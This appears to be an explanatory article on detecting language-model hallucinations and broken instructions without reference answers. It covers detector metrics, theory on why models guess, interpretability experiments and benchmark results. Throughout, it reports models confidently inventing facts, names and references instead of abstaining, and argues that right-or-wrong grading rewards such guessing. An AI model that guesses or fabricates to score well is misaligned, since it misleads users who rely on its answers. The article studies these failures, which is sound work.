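# Detecting Factual Hallucinations and Broken Instructions in Language Model Outputs Without Reference Answers

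## The two failures and what can be checked without a reference answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their output is fluent but often fails in one of two ways. It may contain statements that are false or that nothing available supports, which researchers call hallucinations. Or it may fail to follow the user's instructions, by running too long, using the wrong format or including something the user ruled out. Researchers usually test models by comparing their output with a correct answer written in advance. In ordinary use there is rarely such an answer, so any check has to work without one.

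### A library report in 100 words

Suppose a town council gives a model a report on the town library and asks for a summary of at most 100 words, in three bullet points, with no recommendations. The model returns three bullet points totaling 118 words. One bullet puts the rise in evening visits at 23%. The report mentions a rise but gives no figure, and the library's door counter recorded 9%. Another bullet correctly gives 1911 as the year the library opened, but that date isn't in the report. The summary ends by recommending that the council open the library on Sundays.

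The percentage and the date are both claims, meaning single checkable statements that one can take out of a longer text. Factual correctness is whether a claim is true of the world. Faithfulness is whether a given text supports the claim, true or not. The 23% fails on both counts, while the opening date is correct but unfaithful. A claim can also be faithful but incorrect. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that repeats an error from its source document, which misnames the album *1989* as "1988". Correcting the name would make the text unfaithful to the source.

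Faithfulness is usually the easier of the two to check. Anyone with the report can establish that nothing in it supports 23%, but showing that the number is false requires the door counter's records. However, a faithfulness check also flags the opening date, which is true but not in the report, and the council might not object to it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, called such true additions "factual hallucinations" and found no consensus among researchers on whether to tolerate them. They favoured allowing them if they improved the summaries. Yet when they had people examine summaries of 500 news articles, over 90% of the material the models had added from outside the article was wrong. Those models are long obsolete and the figure is now only of historical interest, but researchers still disagree about true additions.

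The council's instruction also contains three constraints, which are requirements on the form or content of the output. Two are verifiable constraints, because a short program can count words and bullet points. The idea goes back at least to *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which collected 25 types of "verifiable instructions", such as a minimum length or a keyword that must appear a set number of times. The third, "No recommendations", is a judged constraint, because checking it takes understanding. A program that searches for the word "should" would miss "Sunday opening deserves a trial". And if the library report itself recommends Sunday opening, reasonable people could disagree about whether a summary that includes this recommendation breaks the rule. *RECAST* (2025) calls the two kinds of constraint rule-based and model-based,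 and *VerIF* (2025) calls them hard and soft.

The share of constraints that a program can check varies between collections. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), 104 of 234 firm requirements in a set of briefs (44%) included a number that a program could test against the text. In the training set behind *VerIF*, length and keyword constraints made up 22%. The other 78% concerned format, content and style, and *VerIF* classes all format constraints as soft because some of them are hard to check with a program. Neither collection is a sample of ordinary users' requests, so the safest reading is that constraints requiring judgment are too common to leave out.

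| In the summary | Status | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Three bullet points | Verifiable constraint, met | A program that counts bullets |
| 118 words | Verifiable constraint, broken | A program that counts words |
| "Open on Sundays" | Judged constraint, broken | A reader, human or machine |
| Evening visits up 23% | Unfaithful and false | The report for faithfulness, the door counter for correctness |
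| Opened in 1911 | Unfaithful but true | The report for faithfulness, local records for correctness |

### Why a broken instruction is not a hallucination

Some authors would call every fault in the table a hallucination. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) counts "instruction inconsistency" as a type of faithfulness hallucination. In its example, a model is asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and answers the question instead. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) applies the same label to a full paragraph where the user wanted one sentence, and *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) uses the term "instruction hallucination". Similarly, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from NIST, the US standards institute, includes output that diverges from the prompt in its definition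 of "confabulation".

Calling a broken instruction a hallucination has some logic, since the instruction is part of the input and the output departs from it. But checking the two failures takes different evidence. The instruction is enough to check the summary's length, but it doesn't help check the percentage. Nor does meeting the length limit make a summary accurate, since one of 95 words may be entirely invented while one of 118 words is true and faithful throughout. Even *HAD* (2025), whose taxonomy of hallucinations includes missed format, length and tone, attributes those cases to a failure to follow instructions, not to any contradiction in content. It is clearer to reserve "hallucination" for statements and call the other failure a broken instruction.

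*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower definition of hallucination: output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it names Tokyo instead of Paris. The answer is false but matches the training data, so under this definition it is not a hallucination. The distinction matters to developers because outdated answers and invented ones need different repairs. It is harder to apply when checking outputs in use, since hardly anyone outside the developer can inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues had to assume, for two of their three new tests, that the training data included Wikipedia. The broader sense, in which a hallucination is either false or unsupported by anything available, is workable for checking outputs in use,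 as long as one specifies each time which of the two is meant.

### Why the reference answer is missing

A reference answer is a correct answer that somebody wrote or approved in advance. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to score an output by its similarity to a reference. For the library report, a clerk would write a good summary and a program would measure how closely the machine's version resembles it. This is expensive because people have to write and verify the references. One reference is often not enough, since many differently worded summaries would be equally good.

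In use, the difficulty is more basic, because a council that already had a good summary would not ask for one. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, note that references may be unavailable when a system must estimate quality in real time. *PoQ-Judge* (2026) reports that, in an earlier audit, the best predictor of an answer's quality was its similarity to a reference answer, with a correlation of 0.73, but a live network has no reference answers from which to compute it.

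Most of what people do with these systems comes without a reference answer. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations up to mid-2025, found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing accounted for three-quarters of the total. A writing task such as a birthday speech has no single right version, and people who ask a factual question usually don't have the right answer to compare against.

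Waiting for the correct answer does not reliably help either. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources on monitoring deployed systems and found that correct labels arrive late, never arrive, or are lost because someone has already intervened. For example, a clerk who deletes the 23% before publication also prevents the complaint that would have shown it was wrong.

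### How a model produces text

How the text is generated partly determines what else a check can use. A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and repeats. After "evening visits rose by", the model might give "23" a probability of 12% and "20" a probability of 11%. No step in this loop involves reading the door counter or counting words, although many products attach a search engine or other tools to the model. NIST observes that this kind of statistical prediction can produce both accurate and inaccurate text.

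Because the choice of token is partly random, the same prompt can produce different answers, and a checker can compare them. The model also computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A researcher with access to these can use them to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is sound.

Huang and colleagues divide a model's training into three stages, and trace hallucinations to the data, the training process, and the generation of text. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. The model learns grammar and many facts this way, but it still continues text rather than answering requests. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses, a second model learns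 to predict their rankings, and the developers train the language model to earn high predicted rankings. Developers can also use programmed checks in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open-source models, describes writing tasks that each have one to five verifiable constraints. The developers kept a response as training text only if it passed every check.

### What a check can use instead

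A reference-free check is one that uses no reference answer. For the word limit, the instruction is enough. For the percentage, the supplied report is the obvious evidence, and a web search might turn up the library's published visitor numbers. (Usage differs here: *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) calls checks against outside evidence "reference-based". But a system can search at the moment of use, when nobody can supply an answer key.)

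Without a source or a search result, one can ask the model for the same summary ten times and see whether 23% recurs or is replaced by figures such as 17% and 31%. The degree of agreement among the answers is called sampling consistency. Token probabilities and activations may hold a similar signal. One can also use a judge model, a language model that decides whether the output is correct or meets a constraint. The "blind judge" in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) is given only the question and the answer, and is instructed to look for warning signs such as suspiciously specific details. A person can read the summary too, though people tend to accept what a machine proposes even when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. The model could also have stated that it had no figure for evening visits, which researchers call abstention.

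Except for counting words and bullets, these methods mostly measure a proxy for the fault. Sampling consistency detects disagreement between samples, so a model that gives the same wrong number every time will pass, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* points out. A blind judge that suspects a figure of 23% because it is so specific has as much reason to suspect a true figure of 9%. The German word *Kater* means both "tomcat" and "hangover", and Deutsch and colleagues found that a reference-free translation metric scored "he has only one powerful cat" higher than the human translation, "he only has quite a hangover".

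### Counting a detector's errors

A detector is any procedure that gives an output a score or a verdict for a suspected failure. *OpenHalDet* (2026) treats each detector it compares as producing a single risk score, with a higher score meaning the output is more likely to be faulty. An operator turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold, and the system flags every output that scores above it. A false alarm is a sound output that the detector flags, and a miss is a faulty output that it passes.

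Suppose a model produces 1,000 summaries, of which 5% are faulty. A detector catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Someone who checks every flag will find nothing wrong in about seven cases out of ten, and 10 faulty summaries will still go out because the detector didn't flag them. The share of correct verdicts, 89.5%, is nearly useless as a measure because a detector that never flagged anything would reach 95%.

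Precision is low because the base rate, the share of outputs that are faulty, is low. Sound summaries outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more flags than catching most of the faulty ones. The same detector would have a precision of 89% if half the summaries were faulty, and about 7% if only 1% were. Cherif found that hallucination rates differed by a factor of 37 across three subject domains, so a precision figure from one domain may not hold in another. At the original base rate of 5%, catching every faulty summary would raise precision only to 34%, while cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% of sound summaries would raise it to 81%.

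Researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the base rate or on any one threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random faulty output above a random sound one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. If two faulty summaries score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the faulty summary scores higher in five of the six faulty-sound pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. The best of six methods in Cherif's comparison, which used small models, reached 69%. Three of the others did worse than guessing because they tended to give higher risk scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be wrong in most of its flags, as in the worked example, where the detector's yes-or-no verdicts give an AUROC of 85%.

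All these numbers presuppose that somebody has settled which outputs are faulty, and the people or programs that do so may disagree. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement beyond what chance would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two clerks read the same 100 summaries and each find a recommendation in ten, but only five of those summaries are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100, but two clerks who each picked ten at random would agree on 82 on average, so kappa is (90 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.44. Raters who read carefully can still have a low kappa if they follow different rules. The labelling rule in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) does not treat a detail as hallucinated merely because the reference lacks it. A rater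 who followed that rule would accept the library's opening date, but one who checked for faithfulness to the report would reject it.

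## Theory: why models guess and what a detector can learn

The library report gave no figure for evening visits, so the model could have left it out rather than guess. Theorists have tried to explain why models guess in such cases, and to work out whether a detector could learn to catch the guesses. The most developed explanation is in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They argue that learning to predict text produces false statements even when the training text contains none, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing. They define a hallucination as a plausible false statement.

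### Generating text is harder than judging it

Kalai and colleagues begin with the task of deciding whether a statement is valid, which is simpler than writing one. In their hypothetical "Is-It-Valid" test, half the statements are valid and are drawn as often as they occur in the source of the training text. The other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can be used to classify these statements, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. If there are E plausible falsehoods, the rule is to label a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and invalid otherwise.

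Their theorem connects the mistakes on this test with the falsehoods that the model generates:

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between how often the model generates texts above the 1/E threshold and how often those texts occur in the training source.

For one person's birthday, suppose only 365 texts are plausible, one for each date, so that V is 1 and E is 364. A model with no information about the date gives each text a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every text invalid, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No text lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, just below the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

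The factor of two applies to both kinds of error the rule can make. Each falsehood it accepts makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates that falsehood with a probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. For valid texts that the rule rejects, the argument needs calibration. If these texts make up 30% of the training source, a calibrated model must also generate below-threshold texts 30% of the time. It gives each of them a probability of at most 1/E, so the valid ones have a total probability of at most V/E, and the rest of the 30% is false.

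The theorem would be false without δ, since a model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Such a model is badly calibrated because the training text mostly contains answers, so δ is close to 1 and the bound is trivial. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pre-training. If the model generated above-threshold texts too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities by a common factor would improve the fit, so a model at its best fit has no such gap. This reasoning doesn't extend to later stages of training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reproduces measurements in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

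The bound is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions, because they have one false answer for each true one, which makes V/E equal to 1. A separate theorem for multiple choice shows that errors can have causes other than missing facts. For example, an old-fashioned model that predicts each word from the previous two should continue "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it..." with "his mind". But its input is only "out of" in both cases, so if the two prompts are equally common it must be wrong at least half the time.

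### Facts that follow no pattern

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling mostly follows rules, but it can only memorise birthdays. Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts are missing from the training data. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 logged sightings are of species that appear only once in the log, the birdwatcher should expect about a 20% chance that the next bird is a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

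The once-seen birthdays indicate how many others the model never saw, though the model may still answer the once-seen ones correctly. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a calibrated model that memorises every fact in its training data, including those seen once, and guesses uniformly on the rest. Its error rate almost equals the bound, so nobody can raise the bound much without adding assumptions.

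"At least 20%" is shorthand for a longer formula. With N training examples and a once-seen share of s, the theorem holds with 99% probability and gives

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays with s at 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million examples, even if δ is zero. It rises to 18% with 100 million examples.

The theorem assumes that the facts are independent, that each has a single wording, that the training text is true and that questions come up as often as they did in training. Kalai and colleagues admit that the last assumption is unrealistic, but expect even more errors where it fails. I think independence is the assumption whose failure could mean fewer errors, since a model can often work out an unseen fact from related ones, such as the year someone left school from their year of birth.

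Counting rare facts explains only some hallucinations. Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though few references should appear only once, since they recur in publication lists, CVs and other people's bibliographies. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum, but Kalai and colleagues need another cause: a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

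### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Developers could use later training to teach a model to abstain, but the *Nature* paper's second claim is that standard tests discourage this. A right-or-wrong test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. In the example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests, and only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini (20.6% against 16.0%) but answered far more questions wrongly (76.8% against 20.8%).

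The traditional remedy is to penalise errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, then

expected score of answering = p − L(1 − p)

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right and L the penalty for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so the best strategy is to answer only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, as in the right-or-wrong test.

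The operator of a detector can use the same rule. If printing a wrong figure would do the council nine times as much harm as printing a right one would do good, the council should print a figure only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. To apply the rule, the operator needs scores that are real probabilities. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on how the detector ranks outputs.

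The right penalty for an error depends on the use. An invented expansion of an acronym is usually harmless, while a wrong capacity limit for an elevator could hurt someone, and the question alone doesn't show how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the grading rule in the question, for example that an error loses 3 points or that abstaining earns 75% of the credit. They want developers to add such rules to the main existing tests, because a low score on a separate hallucination test has little influence next to a high score on a famous leaderboard. In their trial with four models, making a model abstain when two of its answers disagreed lowered ordinary accuracy but raised scores under open rubrics. Without this method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 even though the rule was stated, so they would have done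 better by never answering.

Guessing is, almost by definition, the best strategy on a right-or-wrong test, but the evidence that such tests are a main reason why deployed models guess is indirect. It consists of a review of popular tests and the reasonable assumption that developers choose models by their scores. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Wei Xing, an academic writing on the news site ScienceAlert, objects that better tests would leave the commercial incentives in place, since users want confident answers and estimating confidence takes extra computation. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. These points suggest that changing the tests would fix only part of the problem.

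### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. In the 2025 version, they describe a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is very limited as a language model.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the best-known argument on the other side in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define a formal world in which each question has exactly one correct output, and they count any other output as a hallucination. They then number all models and all questions, and define the correct answer to each question to be different from the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model is therefore wrong at least once, and a variant of the construction makes each of them wrong on infinitely many questions. The proof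 covers every model of the current type, however much data it has seen.

But this truth was constructed only to defeat the models, and nothing suggests that birthdays or library statistics behave that way. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the one correct output is something else, which rules out the database system from the start. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* but dispute its importance, because an infinite set of questions can be extremely unlikely to come up. If the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many numbers are above 20, but their combined probability is less than one in a million.

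Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough error-free training data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. Their proof relies on a program that memorises question-and-answer pairs and returns a blank for everything else, and they admit that this program can need a huge amount of data. For questions of up to 20 characters, using 26 letters and a space, their formula requires more than 10^30 examples. So neither theorem predicts how often a real model will be wrong.

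Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, raise a more serious difficulty because they allow the model to abstain. They require only that it distinguish the facts in its training data from all other plausible statements, using limited memory. This resembles the job of a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that records a set of items but sometimes reports an item as present when it isn't. When facts are very rare among plausible statements, a store that recognises every fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of the non-facts needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. Wrongly accepting 1% takes 6.6 bits per fact, and each halving of that share takes one more bit per fact. With 1,000 facts among a million false statements, a store with a 1% rate still accepts 10,000 false statements.

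Guo and Li also analyze a model with limited memory that must state a probability for each claim and is trained with the standard loss. Its best strategy is to give high confidence to all the facts, and to give each non-fact either zero confidence or the same confidence as a fact. No confidence threshold can then separate the facts from the non-facts that share their confidence. The model can still avoid every error by abstaining more, but it will also withhold facts that were in its training data. The result applies to patternless facts and an ideally efficient model, and Guo and Li point out that giving the model outside documents removes the memory limit.

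Other impossibility results also depend on what is required of the model. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) lists work on the trade-off between validity and coverage, in which a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or miss some valid ones. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proves that when a model's components compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them meets four requirements at once: truthful reporting, no unearned confidence, a contribution from every relevant component and the best available answer. Hallucination here means excess confidence, so even a true answer can count as one. Karpowicz also states that the result doesn't show that every model or query must fail. None of these proofs rules out a system that avoids falsehoods by answering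 fewer questions. The practical dispute is over how many unanswered questions users would accept.

### What a detector can learn from examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study whether a detector can learn from examples if a language model produces falsehoods. The detector has a list of candidate worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it, but doesn't know which one is real. It receives true statements from the real world one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether a given statement is true in a given candidate world, and whether the language model would produce it. After each statement it receives, the detector guesses whether the model ever produces a falsehood.

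Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed exactly when the real world can be identified from the same stream of true statements. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin studied that identification problem between the 1960s and 1980, and their results imply that it is unsolvable for most collections of candidate worlds.

Suppose, for example, that a library either opens every day forever or closes for good after some unknown day. A model generates the claim that the library is open every day, and the detector receives only records of days when it was open. If the detector receives only "open on day 1", repeated indefinitely, it must eventually conclude that the library has closed and flag the claim as a hallucination. An adversary then sends "open on day 2" until the detector flags the claim again, then "open on day 3", and so on forever. These records cover every day, so the library never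 closes and the claim is true, yet the detector keeps flagging it.

(Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which the true statements of world *i* are the multiples of *i*, and they take detection to be impossible there. That is a mistake, because the smallest number in the stream eventually reveals *i*. Their theorem doesn't depend on the example.)

The difficulty disappears if the stream contains every statement, correctly labelled as true or false. If the library closed after day 7, the stream will eventually include "open on day 8", labelled false. The detector only has to wait for a labelled falsehood that the model would produce. This method works for every countable collection of worlds.

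Detection is "possible" here only in the sense that, from some point on, all of the detector's verdicts are right. The theorem sets no limit on how many examples that takes, and the operator can't tell when the point has passed. Until then, a model may pass only because its falsehoods haven't come up yet. The verdict is also about the model as a whole, and we already know that every current chatbot sometimes produces falsehoods. The council needs a verdict on one percentage. A stream that eventually labels every statement also amounts to a complete answer key, which a reference-free check has to do without. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs, whether it can cope with wrong labels and how much computation it requires. They see their result as support for training with human feedback, but it gives no estimate of how much such feedback would help.

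The negative result is also narrow, since it applies to a detector that has seen only true statements and must eventually be right in every possible world. The theorem doesn't account for the information a detector gets from a supplied report or a search result, and it doesn't rule out a detector that catches 80% of faulty outputs.

For everyday checking, I think the Is-It-Valid test is the better guide to what labels can do. If a classifier's training data doesn't cover a person, it does no better than chance at telling that person's true birthday from a random false one, even if it was trained on labelled falsehoods. OpenAI compares this to labelling pet photographs with the pets' birthdays, since no number of photographs would let a system predict a new pet's birthday. A detector may still be able to tell that the model is guessing, and a guess among 365 dates is nearly always wrong.

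### Why agreement is not truth

Comparing several answers from the same model can reveal a guess. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it was known. They got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn, but the disagreement alone showed that at least two answers were wrong.

This check would work almost perfectly for the calibrated model in the supplement, which always repeats a memorised date and whose guesses match only once in 365 pairs. If 20% of the questions are about people it never saw and the model answers every question, fewer than one in 1,000 of the matching pairs will be wrong.

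Real models don't always spread their guesses evenly. If a model gives answer *i* with probability qᵢ, the chance that two independent answers match is

q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + ...

This sum does not depend on which answer is true. A model that gives one date 90% of the time will match itself in at least 81% of pairs, whether the date is right or wrong. Agreement therefore measures how concentrated the model's answers are, and it is evidence of truth only to the extent that they tend to concentrate on true answers. Disagreement is also inconclusive, because a model that gives the right date 60% of the time and spreads the rest across many wrong dates will contradict itself in most pairs.

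A model's repeated answers can also agree and still be wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. The correct answer is 1, so at least five of the ten answers were the same wrong number. Such models process tokens instead of letters, and drawing more samples doesn't change that. A falsehood that is common in the training text can also make the samples agree on a wrong answer.

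A strong association can also produce a stable error even when the model has the facts it needs. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be there. In a test on pairs of similar scientists, models often chose the wrong person even though they correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts. The paper also offers a theorem in which the more frequent association determines the answer, but the theorem assumes that the evidence in the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

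Karpowicz argues that in the worst case no internal signal can certify that a statement is true, because the truth lies outside the model. That would apply to token probabilities and activations as well as agreement between samples. With a trusted source, a detector can sometimes certify that an answer is faithful to the source, but not that it is correct.

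## Controlled experiments on when models invent facts and drop instructions

The theory of guessing explains why a model might invent a fact it never learned, but not what happens inside the model when it does. To find out, experimenters change one thing, such as a name, a prompt or the number of instructions, and keep everything else the same. If the failure then appears, the change caused it. Comparing different models gives weaker evidence about causes, because models also differ in size, training data and many other respects.

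### Names that a model recognises

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic broke Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activations down into "features", patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a famous name. They found that features leading to "I can't answer" are active by default, and that a familiar name activates other features that suppress them. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise.

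They then artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking the model about Batkin, and it claimed that he plays chess. Since the question was the same, this is good evidence that the features control whether the model answers or declines.

The "known" signal can also fire wrongly without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. They attribute this to his name being familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. This explanation fits the features they traced, but one example can't show how many hallucinations arise this way.

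In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used questions about athletes, films, cities and songs to find similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made a model decline questions about entities it recognised, and strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The mechanism therefore appears in more than one company's models. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so how well the results describe current ones is an open question.

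### Questions about things that don't exist

If a name is invented, any specific answer about it is wrong. Experimenters can therefore count hallucinations without an answer key, as long as they check that nothing by that name exists. The third new test in *HalluLens* works this way, and its subjects include invented animals, medicines and businesses.

In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models on 200 made-up bacterial names. Fifty were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", and 50 were Latin-sounding names, such as *Solispira lumina*. The other 100 combined a real genus or species name with an invented one, as in *Mycobacterium ferrum*. The prompt asked each model to rate its knowledge of the species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to answer "NA" if the name wasn't real or no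 information was available.

Münch and colleagues counted any rating other than "NA" as a hallucination. This is a mild kind, since a rating only implies knowledge of the species and doesn't require inventing a trait. The models hallucinated in about a third of all responses, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. All 57 models date from 2023 to 2025, so these rates describe older models.

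The differences between models don't show what causes the failure, but the researchers also varied the prompt. The shortest version described the knowledge levels in general terms. A longer one added an explicit instruction to answer "NA" for unreal species, and the longest also gave concrete criteria, such as the number of scientific articles about a species. Llama 3 8B had an error rate of 98% with the shortest prompt, 97.5% with the middle one and 74% with the longest. The instruction to answer "NA" thus made almost no difference to this model. The longest prompt helped somewhat, but it isn't clear which part of it helped, because several things changed at once. For larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error rate was at most 1.5% with any of the three prompts.

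A fair test of whether a model can tell what it knows needs real names as well as invented ones, because a model that always answered "NA" would score perfectly on invented names alone. GPT-5 nano and GPT-4 answered "NA" for about twice as many real species as other models did, so their good results on invented names may partly reflect general caution.

On real species, GPT-4's ratings of its own knowledge tended to rise with the number of Google results for the name (rank correlation 0.70). For GPT-4o mini the correlation was only 0.36, largely because it rated its knowledge as extensive for 1,391 species, compared with 111 for GPT-4. The pattern fits the idea that familiarity with a name drives a model's confidence, but a correlation can't establish this. Models can also learn more facts about widely discussed species, so high confidence may often be justified.

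### Factual errors in late 2026

An obscure real subject may be harder for a model than an invented one, because the name is familiar even though the model lacks the fact. Measuring errors on real subjects does require an answer key. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. A model's score ranges from −100 to 100 and is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower the score.

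The best model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test scored 4.8 in November 2025, and only three models scored above zero. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra led the same test with 44, according to its results page. Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026 to remove questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the revised test, gives the definition:

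hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This means that when Astra failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time instead of declining or answering in part. It doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers were false. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, had a lower rate of 55%, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than Astra.

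Other developers' models have much lower hallucination rates on the revised test, with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon's overall score of 54 implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly (68%), but its score of 46 implies that it also answered about 22% wrongly, for a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. At these settings, Carbon was much better at abstaining instead of giving a wrong answer. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead of one, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

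The hallucination rate can also make a weak model look better than it is. The small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original test, 1%, which means it skipped or only partly answered 99% of the questions it didn't get right.

Invented references have become much less common. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, though some other models still did.

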